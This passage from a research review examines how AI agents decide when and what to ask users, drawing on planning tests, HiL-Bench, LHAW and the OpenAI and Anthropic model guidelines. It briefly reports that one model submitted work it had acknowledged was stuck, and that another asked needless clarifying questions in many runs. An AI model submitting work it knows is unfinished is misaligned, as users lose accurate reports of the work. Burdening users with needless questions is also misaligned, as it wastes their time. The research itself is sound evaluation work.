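If there is no meeting, the direct ticket costs $120 more than necessary, which is 86% of the cheap fare. It is still the safer choice, so knowing about the meeting is worth 0.86. If the direct ticket cost $154, knowing would be worth only 0.1, because the assistant could buy that ticket as a precaution for little extra. If the meeting were late enough for either flight, knowing about it would be worth nothing.

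Unlike the value of information, this measure uses no probabilities, so it doesn't rely on a model's probability estimates. But it gives an unlikely fact as much weight as a likely one. A question about whether the traveller has a meeting would get the same score whether half of travellers had meetings or only one in a thousand did.

The measure also separates facts that change the plan from facts that only change how good the result is. In one task, the agent plans a mixture of sweets for a company. Without the true price of glucose syrup, the best profit would appear to be $3,250 instead of $2,800, but the best mixture is the same at either price, so asking about it has no value for the plan. The price of maltose does change the mixture, so the agent should ask about that.

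Tang and colleagues tested whether agents can tell the difference by pairing many of the important facts with similar ones that don't change the best plan. In one task, the first of two vehicles has to be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40, but only the first deadline affects the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that reasons about its plan should ask mainly about the first vehicle.

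The researchers tested four models, mainly on the first plan each submitted, before anyone told it that something was wrong. The table compares that plan with the one the same model made when it had all the facts from the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
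| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

All four models planned far better than they gathered information. The three that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered, but also 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. In a group of 17 larger tasks, they learned facts that didn't matter at least as often as facts that did. Asking more was not enough, since GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task in this group and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

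Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice. These revisions reduced the average loss to between 0.42 and 0.62, and even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. A test that scored only the final result would therefore have hidden most of the differences in how well the models asked.

The test is harder than ordinary life because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Are there any other constraints?" reveals nothing. This rule stops an agent from getting every fact with one general question, but a real dispatcher would probably answer that question, and it may be the best one to ask. The missing information is also mostly facts about operations, such as closed roads and broken trucks, rather than personal preferences. Three of the four models are "Flash" versions, which developers build for speed and low cost, so the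 largest models may do better.

The researchers checked the main result with 19 people, who played the operator in 79 sessions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable in 33% of these sessions, compared with 6% when it received all the facts in the first message. With an ordinary simulated operator, it failed 49% of the time when it had to ask. But people were less helpful than the simulated operator after a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, they rejected the plan or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would fix it, while the simulated operator withheld the fact in 7%. The researchers adjusted a second simulated operator to behave more like the people and used it for the results in the table.

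The value of a fact can depend on what else the agent knows. In the task with two vehicles, the first vehicle's deadline is worth 0.35 to an agent that knows only the records, but less than 0.01 to one that knows all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride, by contrast, is worth nothing by itself but 0.14 once the agent knows the rest. A method that looks only one question ahead would therefore assign no value to asking about the ride limit first.

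The agents could have searched for many of these facts themselves, because they could also use a solver. An agent could change one entry in the records at a time, such as a vehicle's return time, and ask about it only if the best plan changed. Changing two entries together would find some of the facts that matter only in combination, but would take more computing. With the two Lisbon tickets, the assistant can start from the cheap one and list what would make it buy the direct one instead, such as an early meeting, an employer who pays or a dislike of long layovers. It should then ask the traveller about the things on that list.

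## When in a task to ask, and what current systems do

An assistant that has listed what would change its plan still has to decide when to ask about it. If it asks before doing any work, it may bother the traveller with a question it would soon have answered itself, but if it waits an hour, it may already have made other bookings based on a guess.

### How an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose an upper limit on what an answer can still be worth partway through a task. Let V(0) be the value of having the information at the start, and C(t) the share of the work that depends on a guess about it by time *t*. Then:

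V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose the assistant arranges the whole Lisbon trip in ten steps, and knowing whether the traveller wants the cheapest fare or a direct flight is worth 3.2 at the start. The first two steps, reading the calendar and searching for flights, don't depend on the answer, but the other eight do. After five steps, three of the ten have relied on a guess, so the answer is worth at most 3.2 × 0.7 = 2.24. After nine steps, seven have relied on a guess, and the answer is worth at most 3.2 × 0.3 = 0.96, which is less than the 1 needed to justify asking.

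The example counts committed steps as a share of the whole job. Gulati and colleagues define C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far, but under that definition a single guess at the first step would make the answer worthless from then on.

The limit also assumes that the agent can't undo its work. If the assistant could change all its Lisbon bookings at the end for a total cost of 3, learning that the traveller wanted the direct flight would still raise the result from 2 to 7. With a 40% chance of that answer, the question would be worth 2.0, although the formula gives a limit of only 0.64. The limit can also be far too high, because the formula counts buying a ticket as one step, like opening a web page. After the assistant buys a non-refundable ticket at step three, the answer is worth nothing for that choice, but the formula gives a limit of 2.88.

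Waiting also has a benefit, because the agent may find the answer by itself. If there is a 30% chance that the calendar or the flight search will provide the answer, taking those two steps first may spare the traveller a question, which is worth 0.3 on average. The assistant loses nothing by waiting, because neither step relies on a guess. If the steps did rely on one, the delay would lose at least 3.2 × C under the formula, so waiting would be worthwhile only if less than about 9% of the work came to depend on the guess. An assistant should therefore usually look for the answer first, then ask just before the first step that depends on it.

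### What happened when the answer came late

Gulati and colleagues tested how quickly information loses its value by giving it to agents at fixed times. Each of the 84 task variants lacked one or more details. A program gave the agent the missing detail in a user message after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took. In two further conditions, the agent had the detail from the start or never got it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the information's value separately from the agents' ability to notice that they needed it.

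The researchers ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on three existing benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on one of them, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. Each model tried each task three times in every condition, and the task counted as a success if at least one attempt succeeded. The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short jobs that require outside tools such as databases and search services. The table shows the success rates when the missing information was the goal (what the agent should produce) and when it was the input (which data or files the agent should use).

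| When the agent got the information | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but the benefit was gone by 70% of the way through the task. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without guidance all the models produced a format meant for programmers. When they were told at 10%, they used the right format from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

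Agents can sometimes make up for a missing input by exploring. When a task mentioned "the customer database" without naming the right table, agents looked through the tables until they found it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task, but their figures support this only weakly. At the 30% and 50% points, success was 0.03 higher than with no information, which is less than one extra success among the 28 pairings of a model with a task. By that measure, information about the goal kept its value slightly better than information about inputs.

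The goal results are also based on only 18 pairings. Fourteen succeeded when the information came 10% of the way through the task and nine when it came at 30%, so the steepest part of the fall is a difference of five pairings. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a statistically significant benefit only for goals and constraints, only in tasks where agents always failed without the information, and only when it came no later than 30% of the way through.

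In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, clarification could help even late in a task, which contradicts their summary's claim that any kind does more harm than good after the midpoint. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, agents that received information 70% or 90% of the way through the task did better than agents that never received it, for all four kinds of information tested. Agents that learned the goal at 90% succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Late answers may have helped more there than on MCP-Atlas because coding agents can rewrite code they have already written. Even on MCP-Atlas, the only clear harm came from learning about an input at 90%.

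For the Lisbon trip, the most relevant results are probably those for constraints, such as a budget or a filter. On MCP-Atlas, agents did equally badly at these tasks with or without the missing constraint, so we can't learn anything about timing from those results. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents succeeded 81% of the time when they had the constraint from the start or learned it 10% of the way through, 68% when they learned it 90% of the way through, and 56% when they never learned it. Agents that learned it at 90% therefore still got about half the benefit of having it from the start.

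Agents still waste work when answers come late. When the answer came 10% of the way through a SWE-Bench Pro task, agents took an average of 0.7 actions they wouldn't have taken with full information. When it came 90% of the way through, they took 10.4. Some of those actions were exploration that may have been useful, so these figures may overstate the waste.

Gulati and colleagues also argue that the timing effects come from the tasks rather than the models, citing the close correlation between the models' results. The correlations were highest on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. But timing made little difference there, since even fully informed agents rarely succeeded. The high correlations there probably mean that the same tasks were hard for each model.

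### When models choose for themselves

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models ask a simulated user questions at any point. Each model completed 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with missing information. The models were told that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude.

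The researchers conclude that none of these models, all from late 2025, asked at the best time. That is probably too strong, because they identified the best time for asking about goals mainly from the MCP-Atlas results. These sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where learning the goal early had brought no reliable benefit. The researchers also describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, although every task was missing information and it asked in only about half of them. GPT-5.2 asked more than Claude and succeeded less often, in 3% of sessions compared with 11%, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to reveal much about their questions.

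Gulati and colleagues took their tasks from a larger collection. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 variants by removing one or two details from tasks that agents could already do at least partly. They ran agents on each variant to find out whether the missing details mattered. The agents always failed on some variants, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out what was missing on the rest.

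The same models asked far more often in this test. On the variants from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models rank in the same order as in the later study, but the rates differ too much for either set to be treated as a model's fixed rate of asking. The tasks, the software around the model and the wording of its instructions can all affect how often it asks.

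Pu and colleagues found that questions helped most on the MCP-Atlas variants.

| Model | Questions per run | Success when it couldn't ask | Success when it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.8 | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 44% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as the two Claude models for almost the same improvement. Pu and colleagues compare models by their gain per question, so needless questions lower the score. But a model can also score high by asking only the most obviously useful questions and guessing the answers to the rest. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the best gain per question, but it asked in only 18% of runs and improved by 4.8 points, compared with 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Whether an assistant should ask again depends on how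 much the next question would add, which can be much less than the average gain.

Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of the difference. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was ready to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The 142 additional questions therefore added 8.9 points, a little under half as much per question as the first 124. Whether they were worth asking depends on how valuable the user's time is, which Pu and colleagues leave for later work.

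### Missed questions and needless ones

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), combines both kinds of mistake in one score. Its 300 tasks involve repairing software or writing database queries. Each has three to five gaps, such as the lack of a definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick" pit stops in motor racing. The agent can't guess the missing information or find it in its files, but it can ask a simulated colleague, who answers questions about the gaps and calls all others irrelevant.

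The score, ASK-F1, uses precision *P*, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall *R*, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

ASK-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks two good questions and misses the other three gaps scores 57%, yet it will almost certainly fail the task, because every gap matters. If the first agent had found the fifth gap, it could have succeeded but would still have scored under 20%. The score therefore penalizes extra questions, and a person with a lot at stake might reasonably prefer the agent that asks too many.

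The benchmark also shows why asking everything at the start can fail. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the query tasks when it had access to the database and its documentation, but it asked about 11% when it had only the written request. It still noticed many of the contradictions, which were often visible in the request, but it usually had to look at the data to tell that something was missing or ambiguous.

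At the benchmark's launch in April 2026, models solved between 86% and 91% of the query tasks when they had all the information, but between 5% and 39% when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely noticed that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of its failures to do what the user intended, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

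Newer models do much better on Scale Labs' online leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, where scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved when models can ask questions.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

Some of the older models' scores differ from those at launch, so it is safest to compare scores only within this table. Because agents could solve at most about 5% of the tasks without asking, the newer models must be getting far more of the answers they need. But the percentage of tasks solved isn't affected by needless questions, so a model could have improved partly by asking about everything. In Tang and colleagues' planning test, GPT-6.1 Sol uncovered many facts that made no difference to its plan.

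GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions in that planning test, but it could hardly have solved 56% of these tasks without asking several in each. The instructions in HiL-Bench tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out. Some models that seem unwilling to ask may only need to be told that they can.

Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap in the request and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Based on these two figures alone, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of concerning a gap. A further reward at the end, based on the share of gaps the model had found, encouraged it to ask even more readily. Its questions became more precise and more complete, and it solved more tasks.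 Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about databases, so it had learned something more general than which details database users tend to leave out.

### What developers tell their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its rules for models, OpenAI says a model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as the value-of-information rule does. The model should first look for the missing information in context, files or a search, and ask only if it is still unsure. Instead of asking a trivial question, it should state an assumption that the user can correct. By default it should attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. Where possible, it should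 keep working while it waits for an answer.

OpenAI illustrates this with two requests. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that they may have meant another one. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask which team they mean or cover the possibilities, unless its memory shows that they support San Francisco. A wrong guess would do equally little harm in either case, so the difference must be in how likely each guess is to be right.

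For longer jobs, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree beforehand on what the model may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and check. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model replies with a short plan. It proposes a $4,000 budget, sets a 24-hour time limit, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and invites corrections.

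That reply is well timed because no booking depends on a guess yet. One message also covers several preferences, so it burdens the user less than a series of questions. But a user who wants the cheapest fare has to notice the assumption about non-stop flights and object to it. The plan also leaves out the price difference, which the model can't know until it has searched. OpenAI allows the model to gather information and sketch possible plans before asking. For the Lisbon trip, the plan could then ask "$140 with a four-hour wait, or $260 direct?" instead of stating an assumption.

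Developers and users can override the advice about clarifying questions. For example, a developer who asks for only code should get only code, even if it would help to know where it will run. But developers and users can't override the requirements to stay within the agreed limits and to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarizes the aim for agents as filling in details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects."

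Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a more general approach. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI behaviour to bad values, limited knowledge (including of the situation at hand), or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. A model can fill some gaps in its knowledge by asking questions, and knowing when to ask is part of that wisdom. In explaining the document, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically, although it accepts that rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable. For example, a rule to ask before every payment would make a model more predictable, but the model would have to ask even when only one ticket was left and might sell before the person replied.

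### How well models follow the guidance

OpenAI's models mostly follow its Model Spec, by the company's own measurements. Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations covering all the text-based parts of the document in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

On HiL-Bench, however, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the query tasks and 27% in the software tasks. Under OpenAI's rules it should have asked about nearly all of them, because it couldn't resolve them by searching and a wrong guess would ruin the work. Almost half the questions it did ask were irrelevant. The two results are compatible, because Guo and Wolfe didn't test agents and don't report a separate figure for clarifying questions. A model can learn to ask "which Giants?" in a chat without learning to notice, twenty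 steps into a database task, that nobody has defined a "quick" pit stop. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and what a model learns may not carry over to new ones as intended.

OpenAI's models have also asked unnecessary questions. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the runs in which agents asked questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of them, the highest rate of the five models, despite OpenAI's instruction to avoid trivial questions. None of these tests measures whether the model checks before it does something irreversible, which is the part of the policy that matters most for a traveller's money.

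Anthropic's preference for judgment is harder to test, since there is no specific rule to compare with what Claude does. Its models do vary how often they ask. Claude Code stopped to ask more often on complex tasks, and in Pu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. Asking so rarely on the software tasks seems to have been a mistake. Sonnet 4.5 had solved 96% of the original tasks but only 79% of the versions with missing details, whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs on the same versions, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.
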